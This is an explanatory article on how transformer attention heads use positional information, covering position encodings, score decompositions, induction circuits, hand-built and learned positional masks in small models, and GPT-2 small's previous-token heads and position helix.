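# How attention heads in transformers use position, and how the mechanisms are identified in trained models

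## How attention can depend on position

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by moving information between its elements. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Components called attention heads move the information. For each element, a head takes a weighted average of information from the elements it can access. The weights can depend on content, as when a head links a pronoun to its noun. They can also depend on position, as when a head draws on the previous word, whatever that word is. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, describe these as content-based and position-based addressing, and transformers rely on both. A positional head is one whose attention depends mainly on where words are and little on what they are.

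Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, often study positional heads. The behaviour of these heads is easy to state, so researchers can test a proposed explanation closely, and some more complicated mechanisms depend on them. In an early study, *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a Google language model with 144 heads in 12 layers. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous word or word fragment, and five put more than half on the next one. Most of these nine heads were in the lower half of the network. This finding came from attention patterns alone, so it did not explain how the heads' weights produced the behaviour.

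### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector called its embedding, which depends only on the token's identity. The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A typical layer has several attention heads followed by a feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each position separately. Only the heads carry information from one position to another.

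Write x_i for the residual-stream vector at position i. A head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. Training sets the matrices, and they then stay the same for every text. To find out how much position i should take from position j, the head compares the query of i with the key of j. The result is the attention score:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

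Here d is the number of dimensions in the query. In the original transformer of 2017 it was 64, with eight heads to a layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores of one query into attention weights:

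a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The weights in a row are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. Because the softmax divides by the sum, adding the same constant to every score in a row does not change the weights, so they depend only on the differences between the keys' scores.

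Models that generate text from left to right also have a fixed causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores for later tokens to −∞ before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. BERT has no such mask, so it can have heads that attend to the next token.

### Why order disappears without positional information

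In these formulas i and j are only labels. Take the query at the last position n and a head in the first layer, with nothing added to the embeddings to mark position. The head's weighted average is

Σ_j exp(q_n · k_j / √d) v_j / Σ_j exp(q_n · k_j / √d)

If we shuffle the tokens before position n, each token keeps its key and value, so both sums contain the same terms in a different order and the output does not change.

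An attention head without position information cannot distinguish who did the biting in "dog bites man." from who did it in "man bites dog." At the full stop, the head has access to the same four tokens in both cases, so it returns the same vector. It cannot copy a list in order for the same reason. After reading three items and a separator, a model must output the first item, but the head's output at the separator is the same for all six orders of the items. The head also cannot pick out the nth item of a list. It can still detect that "dog" occurs, or what share of the tokens are commas.

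Without a causal mask, adding layers does not make self-attention on its own sensitive to token order. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) points out that self-attention alone makes no use of order, and the MLPs treat every position alike, so shuffling the input merely shuffles the output at every depth. With a causal mask, heads from the second layer on can be sensitive to order. Shuffling the input changes which tokens the intermediate tokens can attend to, so their vectors can change, and this can affect heads in later layers.

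### Where position comes from

The oldest method is to add a position vector p_i to the embedding of the token at position i. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sines and cosines with wavelengths from about 6 to about 63,000 tokens. They also tried vectors learned in training and got nearly identical results. BERT and GPT-2 use learned vectors, one for each position up to a maximum length. Both kinds of vector put position information in the residual stream, where it is available to every later component.

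With sinusoidal position vectors, a head can use absolute positions to attend by relative position. For one frequency ω, position i is encoded as the pair p_i = (sin ωi, cos ωi), and moving one place along the text rotates this pair by a fixed angle. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that a head's query and key weights can contain such a rotation. If the weights turn p_j into p_(j+1) before taking its dot product with p_i, the result is cos(ω(i − j − 1)), which is largest at j = i − 1. Adding the results for several frequencies leaves one tall peak there, because their other peaks fall in different places. The head then attends mainly to the token just before the current one, and is called a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues assume that learned position vectors come to resemble sinusoids, which has to be checked in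 each model.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) leaves the embeddings alone and acts inside each head. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, set out to make the score depend on the two contents and the distance between them, and on nothing else about position. Their solution splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Consider one pair, and let the query there have length |q| and angle α, and the key length |k| and angle β. The encoding turns the query at position i by iθ and the key at position j by jθ. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, here

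|q| |k| cos(α − β + (i − j)θ)

Each coordinate pair's contribution depends on the positions only through i − j. The full dot product is the sum of these contributions, so the whole score also depends on the positions only through i − j. In matrix form, this is (R_i q)ᵀ(R_j k) = qᵀ R_(j−i) k, where R_i is the rotation at position i.

The rotation frequency θ differs from pair to pair. With the values Su and colleagues chose, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a full turn in about 6 tokens, while the slowest pair in a 64-dimensional head takes about 47,000. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) plots how different dimensions respond to distance on quite different scales. Some models rotate only part of each query and key, and the unrotated part matches content regardless of position, according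 to *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025). *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary encoding as the most common choice for standard multi-head attention and its grouped-query variant, in which several heads share their keys.

Su and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the score that generally shrinks as distance grows, which they present as a built-in decay. The score itself doesn't have to follow the bound. In a single pair it rises and falls with distance, and the angle α − β determines where it peaks, so a head can favour a distance other than zero. The identity holds for given q and k, but in deeper layers the vectors used to compute q and k already contain information gathered by earlier heads, so position can also affect the score through q and k.

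A simpler scheme adds a number to the score. In the version that Ke and colleagues attribute to Google's T5 model, this number is a learned bias b_(j−i) that depends only on the distance between the tokens, and all distances beyond some range (128 tokens, say) share one value. An earlier design by Shaw and colleagues instead changes the key by adding a learned vector for the distance, which lets the effect vary with the query. The causal mask also provides information about position, which models trained with no explicit position encoding (NoPE models) can recover.

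### The four terms of a score

With added position vectors, the first layer compares x_i + p_i with x_j + p_j, where x now stands for the bare embedding. Writing M for the product W_Qᵀ W_K and leaving out the division by √d, the score expands into four terms:

(x_i + p_i)ᵀ M (x_j + p_j) = x_iᵀ M x_j + x_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M x_j + p_iᵀ M p_j

- The content–content term x_iᵀ M x_j can make verbs attend to nouns, at any distance.
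- The content–position term x_iᵀ M p_j ties the current token's identity to a place. It could make every full stop attend to the start of the text.
- The position–content term p_iᵀ M x_j ties the current place to a kind of token. It could make tokens near the start favour capitalised words.
- The position–position term p_iᵀ M p_j contains no token at all. It is a fixed table with one entry for every pair of places, and a researcher can compute it from the weights before the model has read anything.

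A previous-token head needs a position–position table with high entries just below the diagonal. Such a table is more flexible than a distance bias in that it can single out the first position for every query. A distance bias over n positions has 2n − 1 free values, one per offset, so it must treat all pairs at the same offset alike. The table's rank, however, cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the head.

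The softmax cancels constants, so a term's effect on the attention weights depends on how much it varies from key to key, not on its raw size. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a trained BERT on a batch of sentences and found that the two mixed terms looked uniform across keys. BERT's first layer therefore apparently makes little use of links between particular words and particular absolute positions. This may be partly because BERT's training data joins passages at random, so a word can appear anywhere. The result is not evidence against links between words and distances. A 2020 design by He and colleagues, which Su and colleagues review, keeps the mixed terms in relative form and drops the position–position term instead.

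Many models also add a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and every key. In the dot product of a query and a key, the key bias adds an amount that depends only on the query. This amount is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The query bias b_Q adds b_Qᵀ k_j, which differs between keys but does not depend on the current token, so it raises some keys' scores relative to others by the same amount for every query in the text. Under rotary encoding, the key bias no longer cancels, because the encoding rotates it by a different angle at each position.

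The expansion is exact for the formula above but does not apply directly to most real networks. These use layer normalisation, which rescales each residual-stream vector before a head reads it, by a factor that depends jointly on token and position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual workaround, which is to treat this factor as a constant and fold the rest of the operation into the weights. Even with this workaround, the vectors no longer split cleanly into x and p after the first layer, because earlier heads and MLPs have added outputs that mix the two.

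### Learned masks are soft

A positional mask is a pattern of scores, produced by a head's own query and key weights, that favours some positions and suppresses others whatever the tokens are. Unlike the causal mask, it never forbids anything. Suppose a head gives its target position a score that exceeds every other score by g, and that n positions are available in all. The target then receives the weight

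1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

For g = 10 and n = 1,000 this is about 0.957, so more than 4% of the attention goes to the other 999 positions. With a gap of 5, the target's share falls from 0.94 among 10 tokens to 0.13 among 1,000. To keep the same share, the gap has to increase by about 2.3 every time the number of competitors grows tenfold.

In practice, the tokens competing for attention do not have equal scores, and the content terms add to the positional terms before the softmax. A strong content match can therefore outweigh a positional preference, so a head that looks purely positional on ordinary text may behave differently when an unusual token appears.

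### The induction circuit

Heads in different layers can combine. In the best-known combination, a positional head in an earlier layer provides input to an induction head in a later one. The induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On the sequence A B C A B, it attends from the second B to C and raises the probability that C comes next. One layer cannot do this with content alone, because the key at C is computed from C's own embedding, which contains no information about the B before it.

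Elhage and colleagues worked out the solution in small two-layer models made of attention heads without MLPs:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from C to the first B and adds information about B to the residual stream at C.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these enriched vectors. The key at C now reflects the token before C.
3. The query at the second B matches keys that carry B in this previous-token slot, so the score is highest at C.
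4. The head copies C's identity to the current position, as a prediction of the next token.

When no earlier occurrence exists, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The real circuit was more complicated than the four steps, because the first-layer head also gave some attention to the current token and the one two back, and two of the induction heads also used the output of another head that attended to the last several tokens. In models with added position vectors, an earlier head can instead copy the position vector of the first B, and a later head can then attend to the position after it.

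### Kinds of evidence

Attention maps, which show a head's weights on chosen texts, are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they often don't reveal what causes a pattern. Clark and colleagues tested whether BERT heads follow grammar by checking how often a word's most-attended word was its grammatical partner. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head was right 70.4% of the time, but always choosing the next word scored 70.2%, so the head could be following either grammar or position. For determiners such as "the", the best head scored 94.3%, while choosing the word at a fixed offset scored 51.7%, so position alone cannot account for the head's accuracy.

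A large attention weight may not have a large effect on the output. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to a separator token, yet Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that changing this attention would hardly change the output. Ferrando and colleagues explain more generally that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors that the head moves. An attention map also doesn't show how a head depends on other heads. For example, an induction head's map doesn't show that it depends on a previous-token head in the layer below.

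Reading the weights directly doesn't depend on a choice of texts. Multiplying M by the position vectors gives the whole position–position table at once. The method works best in the first layer, where the inputs are known in advance. It shows what a head would contribute to a score but not whether the model relies on that contribution, because another head may do the same job. Elhage and colleagues also warn that such weights are not directly comparable between different queries. The calculation can also go wrong. A bug in their software hid some connections between heads in the two-layer model, and they later published a corrected diagram.

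Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing or neutralising it, for instance by replacing its output with zero or with an average, and measuring what gets worse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that redundant pathways make the results harder to interpret. If other heads compensate, a component that the model normally uses can appear dispensable. A drop in performance is ambiguous too, since an output of zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

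Patching replaces an internal activation with one from a run on a different input. If the two inputs differ only in where a token stands, and the patch changes the model's answer to match its answer on the other input, then the patched activation carried usable information about position. Researchers can also patch everything outside a proposed circuit to test whether the circuit alone is enough to produce the behaviour. The result depends on the pair of inputs, and according to Barez and colleagues, an identified circuit typically accounts for only 60–80% of the variance in what it is meant to explain.

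Retraining builds a new model with some ingredient changed. It can show that models can learn a task without the ingredient, but a model trained with it may still use it. It can also be hard to tell which change caused a result. Ke and colleagues retrained BERT without the two mixed terms, and its average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 82.96 to 84.47. The new model also had separate projection matrices for position and treated the first token of each input differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the mixed terms. More than half of the gain came from one test, CoLA, in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical.

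## Positional masks in models small enough to read in full

In a very small model, a researcher can work out every attention score a head could produce. The simplest starting point is a mask written by hand rather than learned.

### A mask written by hand

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, study what transformers with one, two or three attention layers can compute, and they choose the weights for their proofs by hand. They mark position with one-hot vectors: the vector for position i has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. They put this vector alongside the token's embedding instead of adding it, so content and position occupy separate dimensions. The matrix M = W_Qᵀ W_K then splits into four blocks, one for each term of the score. If T is the block that compares positions with positions, then

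p_iᵀ T p_j = T_ij

The block is therefore the position–position table, and one can write a mask by filling in its entries. If the other three blocks are zero, the head's scores depend only on position. Otherwise, content also contributes to the scores, but a large negative T_ij still keeps position i from attending to position j.

Here is a previous-token mask for four positions. Dashes mark pairs that the causal mask already excludes, and the numbers are scores after division by √d.

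| Query at | Key at 1 | Key at 2 | Key at 3 | Key at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | – | – |
| 3 | −10 | 0 | −10 | – |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Position 1 has no predecessor, so it attends to itself. In the last row, position 3 receives 1 / (1 + 3e^(−10)), or about 0.9999 of the attention. If the tokens at positions 4 and 1 match in content, and the match adds 6 to their score, position 1 has a score of −4 and receives about 2% of the attention. A match that added 12 would raise the score to 2 and give position 1 88% of the attention.

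Chen and Zou's model replaces the softmax with ReLU, which sets every negative score to zero. A mask entry of −10 therefore excludes a pair completely unless the content adds more than 10 to the score.

These small models use a positional mask to answer questions from context. In the prompt "a=x b=y a=", the right answer is x. A purely positional head in the first layer combines each three-token group of question, equals sign and answer into one vector. The second layer compares the final question with these vectors and retrieves the matching answer. The induction circuit divides the work between layers in the same way.

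Chen and Zou also prove that one layer is not enough, whatever its weights. Consider four prompts:

- "a=x b=y a=" and "a=y b=x b=", which both need the answer x
- "a=y b=x a=" and "a=x b=y b=", which both need the answer y

Taken together, the first pair of prompts has the same tokens in the same positions as the second pair. A single ReLU layer adds up a separate contribution from each token, so its outputs sum to the same value for both pairs. For all four answers to be correct, one sum would have to favour x and the other y, so at least one answer is wrong.

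Chen and Zou also trained two-layer models on this task, and the attention maps resembled the construction. This is weak evidence that training discovers such masks, because they initialized the first layer's query and key weights from the hand-built pattern. They report that these tasks can be hard to learn from random weights.

### The rank limit and cheaper codes

One-hot vectors need one dimension for every position, but a head usually has far fewer dimensions, and the rank of its table cannot exceed the number it has. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change its softmax, so a table with 10 in each row's target cell and 0 elsewhere gives the same attention weights as the one above. For n positions, this table has rank n − 1, so a head with 64 dimensions cannot produce it exactly for 1,024 positions.

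Attention requires only that the target's score exceed the others by a wide enough gap, so the model does not need the exact table. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), a study of how transformers learn arithmetic on long numbers, uses a much shorter code for each position, its number written in binary with 1 and −1 as the digits. P digits can label 2^P positions. The dot product of a code with itself is P, and with any other code it is at most P − 2, because each differing digit lowers the product by 2.

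To shift attention back by one place, the models store two codes with each token, one for its own position and one for the next. The query uses the token's own code and the key uses the next position's code, so the query at position i matches the key at position i − 1. A multiplier M scales the scores, so the score for position i − 1 exceeds every other score by at least 2M.

For four positions, the codes are the corners of a square: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). With M = 5, the query at position 4 gives positions 1 to 4 the scores 0, −10, 10 and 0. The target, position 3, again gets about 0.9999 of the attention, but the code uses two dimensions instead of four. For 1,024 positions it uses ten. M needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Cho and colleagues take M to be at least ½ log(N − 1) + 3 for N tokens, which puts the target's score about 13 above the next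 highest for a thousand tokens.

Two dimensions are enough to rank the scores correctly for any number of positions. If the positions are evenly spaced around a circle and the head rotates each key forward by one step, the previous token always scores highest. But with 1,000 positions, neighbouring points are so close that the previous token leads by only 0.00002 times the scale of the scores, so a lead of 10 would need a scale of about 500,000. Using fewer dimensions therefore requires larger scores. Codes with several frequencies, such as sinusoids, use more dimensions than the circle but need smaller scores. Rotary encoding has this kind of rotation built in, and some heads in Google's Gemma 7B use it.

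Cho and colleagues add a dimension to the head that gives the start-of-sequence token the same score as a perfect match, so a query without a match attends to the start token. In their addition head, each relevant query gives a third of its attention to each of two matching digits and the start token. The start token contributes zero, so the head multiplies its values by three to recover the sum of the two digits.

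The addition head can find both digits because digits of the same significance share a position number. Cho and colleagues also used a standard optimiser to train a one-layer, two-head model with these shared numbers on sums of up to five digits. Averaged over 10,000 six-digit sums, its attention closely resembled the construction, with one head attending to the digits to be added and the other to the tokens that determine the carry. This is better evidence that training can find a positional mask than Chen and Zou's maps are, although the shared position numbers already aligned the digits for the model.

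### A boundary set by a token

A head can also produce a mask without any position vectors. For multiplying a long number by a two-digit one, Cho and colleagues build a head that flags the multiplication sign and everything after it:

1. The query is 1 at every token.
2. The key is 1 at the × sign and 0 at every other token.
3. The value is also 1 at the × sign and 0 elsewhere.

Before the × sign, all available keys are equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly over tokens with a value of 0 and outputs 0. From the × sign onward, the head attends to that sign and outputs 1. The causal mask creates this boundary because earlier tokens cannot attend to the sign. An MLP then combines the head's output with the position codes, and heads in the second layer use the result in their keys.

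As printed, the weights give the × sign a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. In Cho and colleagues' 15-token example, the sign would get about 16% of the last token's attention. For an output close to 1, the head needs a large multiplier, which the construction's other heads have.

The boundary in this mask moves with the text. If the first number has two more digits, the flag starts two tokens later, with no change to the weights. A position–position table would need a fixed boundary.

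### Learning to find the previous token

Two short experiments from January 2026 show what position vectors add in training. In *Sparse attention 2*, Liu trained a single attention layer without position vectors to copy the second-to-last token. With a context of two tokens, the layer learned the task indirectly. The embeddings spread out around a circle, and the query and key weights made each score a negative multiple of the dot product between two embeddings. On a circle, an embedding's dot product is largest with itself, so the current token received the lowest score and the other token got the attention. With a longer context, this method still excludes the current token but cannot distinguish between the earlier ones.

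In the follow-up, Liu, in *Sparse attention 4*, added learned position vectors to a model with two dimensions, a context of four tokens and a vocabulary of 30. The previous position's vector moved to one side of the plane and the other three moved to the opposite side. The separation ran roughly along the direction s = (1, 1), and the learned product of the query and key matrices was

W_Q W_Kᵀ = [−0.41, 1.35; 0.19, −2.25]

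Multiplying this matrix by s on both sides gives −1.1. Because this is negative, vectors on opposite sides score higher than vectors on the same side. The last position therefore gives its highest score to the previous position, the only one on the opposite side.

One direction is enough here because the model answers only at the last position, so only one row of the table matters. On running text, a previous-token head has to attend to a different position for each query. Even in this small task the solution was approximate, and it got worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context and improved with more embedding dimensions.

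In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti and colleagues studied a previous-token head that has to work at every position, as part of an induction circuit. They generated sequences in which most tokens are drawn with fixed probabilities given the previous token, but after certain tokens, the next token depends on the particular sequence. A model can predict that token only by finding what followed the same token earlier.

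Their simplified two-layer transformer has random token and position vectors that stay fixed during training, so the weight matrices have to do all the learning. In the first layer the query is just the input vector. The key matrix that produces a previous-token head is a sum of outer products:

W_K = Σ_(t=2…T) p_t p_(t−1)ᵀ

Each term turns the vector p_(t−1) into p_t and sends any vector perpendicular to p_(t−1) to zero. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying W_K by p_(t−1) gives approximately p_t. The key at each position therefore resembles the query at the next one. With one-hot vectors, the sum would be a table with 1s just below the diagonal, which is the hand-written mask up to scale. With random vectors, the pairs interfere slightly because their dot products are not exactly zero. In 128 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is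 typically about 0.09 in size.

Bietti and colleagues treat such matrices as associative memories, which store pairs and return the second member when given the first. To detect the stored pairs, they use a recall probe. For the first-layer key matrix, it measures the share of positions t for which

t = argmax_s p_sᵀ W_K p_(t−1)

For each previous position, the probe multiplies the matrix by that position's vector and checks whether the result is closest to the vector of the next position. The probe needs no text, so researchers can apply it throughout training. A perfect result doesn't guarantee sharp attention, because the probe doesn't measure how much closer the result is to that vector than to the others. It also compares queries for a fixed key, while the softmax compares keys for a fixed query.

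The model learned the fixed statistics quickly and the induction circuit more slowly. It learned the parts of the circuit in roughly the reverse of the order it uses them. It first learned the second layer's output matrix, which turns an attended token into a prediction of that token, then the second layer's key matrix, and finally the first layer's positional key matrix.

The output matrix can start learning early because attention picks up some signal from the correct token even when it is spread evenly. The previous-token head has little effect on the loss until a later layer can use its output.

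### The most recent even number

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a model whose embeddings, queries, keys and values are all two-dimensional, so a flat plot shows them completely. The model has one attention head, an MLP and learned position vectors, which it adds to the token embeddings.

The vocabulary consists of 12 tokens, which are the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After each plus sign, the model has to output the most recent even number. The context has 8 positions, so there are only 96 combinations of token and position, and Mahajne and Moldwin plotted all of them.

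Training arranged the token embeddings by their role in the task. The even numbers were spaced out at the top of the plane, the odd numbers were bunched in the centre, and the plus sign was far from both. The position vectors formed what Mahajne and Moldwin call a ladder, with position 0 at the bottom and position 7 at the top. Because the position vectors cover a smaller range than the token embeddings, adding them turns each token into a short ladder of eight points but keeps the larger groups intact.

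For a plus sign at a given place, the score of a number at position j has a part that depends on the number and a part that depends on j:

score(+, j) = q₊ · W_K x_j + q₊ · W_K p_j

(This leaves out the division by √d.) The first part is higher for even numbers than for odd ones, and the second rises with j. Plus signs at different positions have similar queries, so the same pattern holds for all of them.

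Mahajne and Moldwin trace the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + through the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being even is worth 40 and each step up the ladder is worth 4. Counting positions from 0, the numbers then have these scores for the final plus sign:

| Number | Position | Parity part | Ladder part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
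| 6 | 4 | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

If the plus signs score low, the 6 gets about 98% of the attention. The total rise in the positional score across the sequence has to be smaller than the difference in score between even and odd numbers, or a late odd number could outscore an early even one. Differences in score among the even numbers also have to be smaller than one positional step, or the head would attend more to some even numbers regardless of recency.

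In the trained model, the final plus sign did attend to the 6. The head copied the value of the 6 to the plus sign's position. Adding this value to the plus sign's vector moved the vector into the region of the plane where the output layers predict 6. At the earlier plus sign, the model attended to the first 4 and predicted 4.

The ladder depends on absolute position, not distance from the query. A plus sign at position 5 would give its highest scores to even numbers at position 7, but the causal mask blocks attention to them. The mask therefore turns a preference for later positions into a preference for recent ones. The preference for later positions comes largely from the content–position term, which links the plus sign to positions in the sequence. Previous-token heads instead use the position–position term, because the position they attend to changes with the query's position.

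The model's error rate on the rule fell from about 90% to nearly zero over 20,000 training steps. It barely changed for about the first 7,500 steps, while the model learned how often each token occurs and how to distinguish the plus sign. As in Bietti and colleagues' experiment, the model learned simple statistics before lookup.

Mahajne and Moldwin analysed only one model, trained from a single random seed, so the even–odd groups and the ladder may be one of several solutions. Two dimensions would also be too few for more complicated rules.

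### A minimal circuit for the indirect object

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the task to short sequences of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a separator. The model has to predict the unrepeated name at the separator.

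Six names give 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the results do not show how the models would handle new sequences.

A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads, the model was right every time, although it had no MLP and no layer normalisation. Adhikari compared the heads' outputs with the directions of the two names. One head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the correct and incorrect names, and the other's mostly along their difference. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name:

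(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The match was not exact, since the difference head also pushed somewhat along the sum.

To find out which head relied on position, Adhikari replaced each name's embedding with the average of all six. This removed the differences in content between names but left their position vectors unchanged. The sum head still attended from the separator to the first two names, so Adhikari classed it as a positional head. The averaged vector still identifies a token as a name, but the third name has the same vector, so only position can explain why the head favours the first two.

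With averaged names, the difference head attended mainly to the position of the repeat. With real names, it also attended, on average, to whichever of the first two names was not repeated. Adhikari concludes that this head combines position with context to find the right name.

In a one-layer model, the separator's attention score for a name depends only on which name it is and where it stands, not on whether the name occurs again elsewhere. An averaged attention map can still make a head appear to search for the unrepeated name. Suppose the difference head scores Mary much higher than John, and the position of the repeat higher than the earlier positions. If Mary is the unrepeated name, the head attends to her only mention. If Mary is the repeated name, it attends to the repeat. Averaged over both cases, half of the attention goes to the unrepeated name and half to the repeat, as if the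 head had compared the names.

The task also has a purely positional solution. One head can copy the names in the first two positions, and the other can subtract the name in the third.

Adhikari then retrained the two-head model without position vectors, and its accuracy was about 70%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two names at random. Some success without position is unsurprising because the answer does not depend on the order of the names. Both heads appeared to attend most to the correct name, but fixed preferences among names can also produce this pattern. For example, a head that always attends to Mary gives her name a weight of 1 when it occurs once and ½ per mention when it occurs twice. On average, the correct, unrepeated name then receives ½ and each mention of the repeated name receives ¼.

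The 70% does not measure how much the original model relied on position vectors, because the retrained model had to find a different solution.

### What carries over to large models

In models with added position vectors, the four-term expansion and the rank limit hold at any size, and some of the tests also work in large models. Researchers can still average out token content, although in deeper layers the vectors already mix content with position. The recall probe requires a known vector for each position, so it is most useful in the first layer.

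The particular circuits are less likely to carry over. A fixed mask can find the names in Adhikari's sequences because they always appear in the same positions, but in ordinary sentences their positions vary. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, solves the natural-language task with several kinds of heads acting in sequence. Adhikari suggests that large models may have more complicated circuits because they learn many tasks at once. The varied wording of real sentences could also explain the difference, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

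The mechanism changed when Adhikari trained a model with a different architecture, two layers of one head each, on the same 60 sequences. The first layer's head was no longer purely positional. At the repeated name, which of the earlier names it attended to more depended on which had been repeated. The second layer used the result mainly in its queries and keys.

Small models can also learn masks that depend on an instruction, for example when they are trained to look up a token by a position stated in the prompt. But in GPT-2 small, the position vectors and masks are by-products of learning to predict ordinary text. The model has 1,024 learned position vectors, and each head has only 64 dimensions, so a head cannot hold an exact one-hot table of positions. Researchers can find out which more compact code the model uses only by examining its weights.

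## How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and many of them attend mainly to the previous token. In an August 2023 analysis on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Adam Yedidia gave evidence against the obvious explanation, that these heads compare position vectors, and proposed another. Yedidia's earlier post, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), is about the position vectors themselves.

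Researchers name GPT-2's heads by layer and head number, counting both from 0. L4H11 is therefore the twelfth head in the fifth layer.

### Which heads attend to the previous token

To find candidate previous-token heads, Yedidia ran a set of prompts through the model and averaged each head's attention map along its diagonals. One diagonal holds the weights that tokens give themselves, the next holds the weights they give the previous token, and so on. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous-token diagonal had the highest average. This criterion is loose because a head can meet it while giving most of its attention to other tokens.

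Yedidia then ranked the heads by the ratio of the second-strongest diagonal to the strongest. A low ratio means that the diagonal for the previous token is much stronger than the diagonal for any other distance. The ratio was 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6 and 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3. The next seven heads had ratios between 0.43 and 0.52.

Yedidia interprets a ratio of 0.33 as meaning that the head gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. That does not follow from the definition. A head could give 30% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to the token before that, spread the other 60% thinly over the rest of the text, and still have a ratio of 0.33.

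Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) directly measured how much attention GPT-2's heads give the previous token on repeated sequences of random tokens, in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. L1H0 gave it only 18%, although its ratio in Yedidia's ranking is 0.47.

### The position helix

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors, each with 768 dimensions. Yedidia found that three directions account for 90% of their variance. Plotted along these directions, the vectors form a helix that makes about two turns over the 1,024 positions. Token embeddings lie mostly outside these directions, so position and token information stay mostly separate when the model adds the two vectors.

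The same helix appeared in eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted, all except GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest version. The 2025 paper *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* found it again in GPT-2's residual stream, averaged over texts and layers. The averaged activations showed a clear pattern by position in six directions, so a three-dimensional helix leaves out some of the structure.

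Each step along a helix is the same rotation plus the same shift along its axis, so a helix would let a head match each position with the one before it, as sinusoidal vectors do. Elhage and colleagues assumed that learned position vectors come to resemble sinusoids, and this roughly holds in GPT-2 small. Gibson (2025) found that the model's position vectors also keep a fairly steady length after about the first 100 positions, which could help keep the effect of layer normalisation similar from one position to the next.

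At least one small model does match positions this way. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a post on a two-layer model without MLPs, describes a previous-token head in the first layer. With the token embeddings removed, the query at position 8 scored position 7 highest, followed by positions 6 and 8 with roughly equal scores. Matching should produce this symmetry, since positions 6 and 8 are equally far from position 7.

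In that model, the head could not attend from position 1 back to position 0 using position vectors alone. The model's induction circuit also failed when a repeated pair started at position 0. It gave the correct continuation a probability of about 0.000007, compared with 0.055 when the pair started at position 1. Position 0 is also unusual in GPT-2 small, where its vector is an outlier that Yedidia left out of the helix plots.

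### Blurring the position vectors

GPT-2's heads do not seem to find the previous token by matching position vectors, which would require a different vector for each position. Yedidia averaged the vectors in groups, so that with groups of ten, for example, positions 20 to 29 all received the same vector. The model's output hardly changed with groups of 5, 10 or 20, and performance started to break down only at around 50 or 100.

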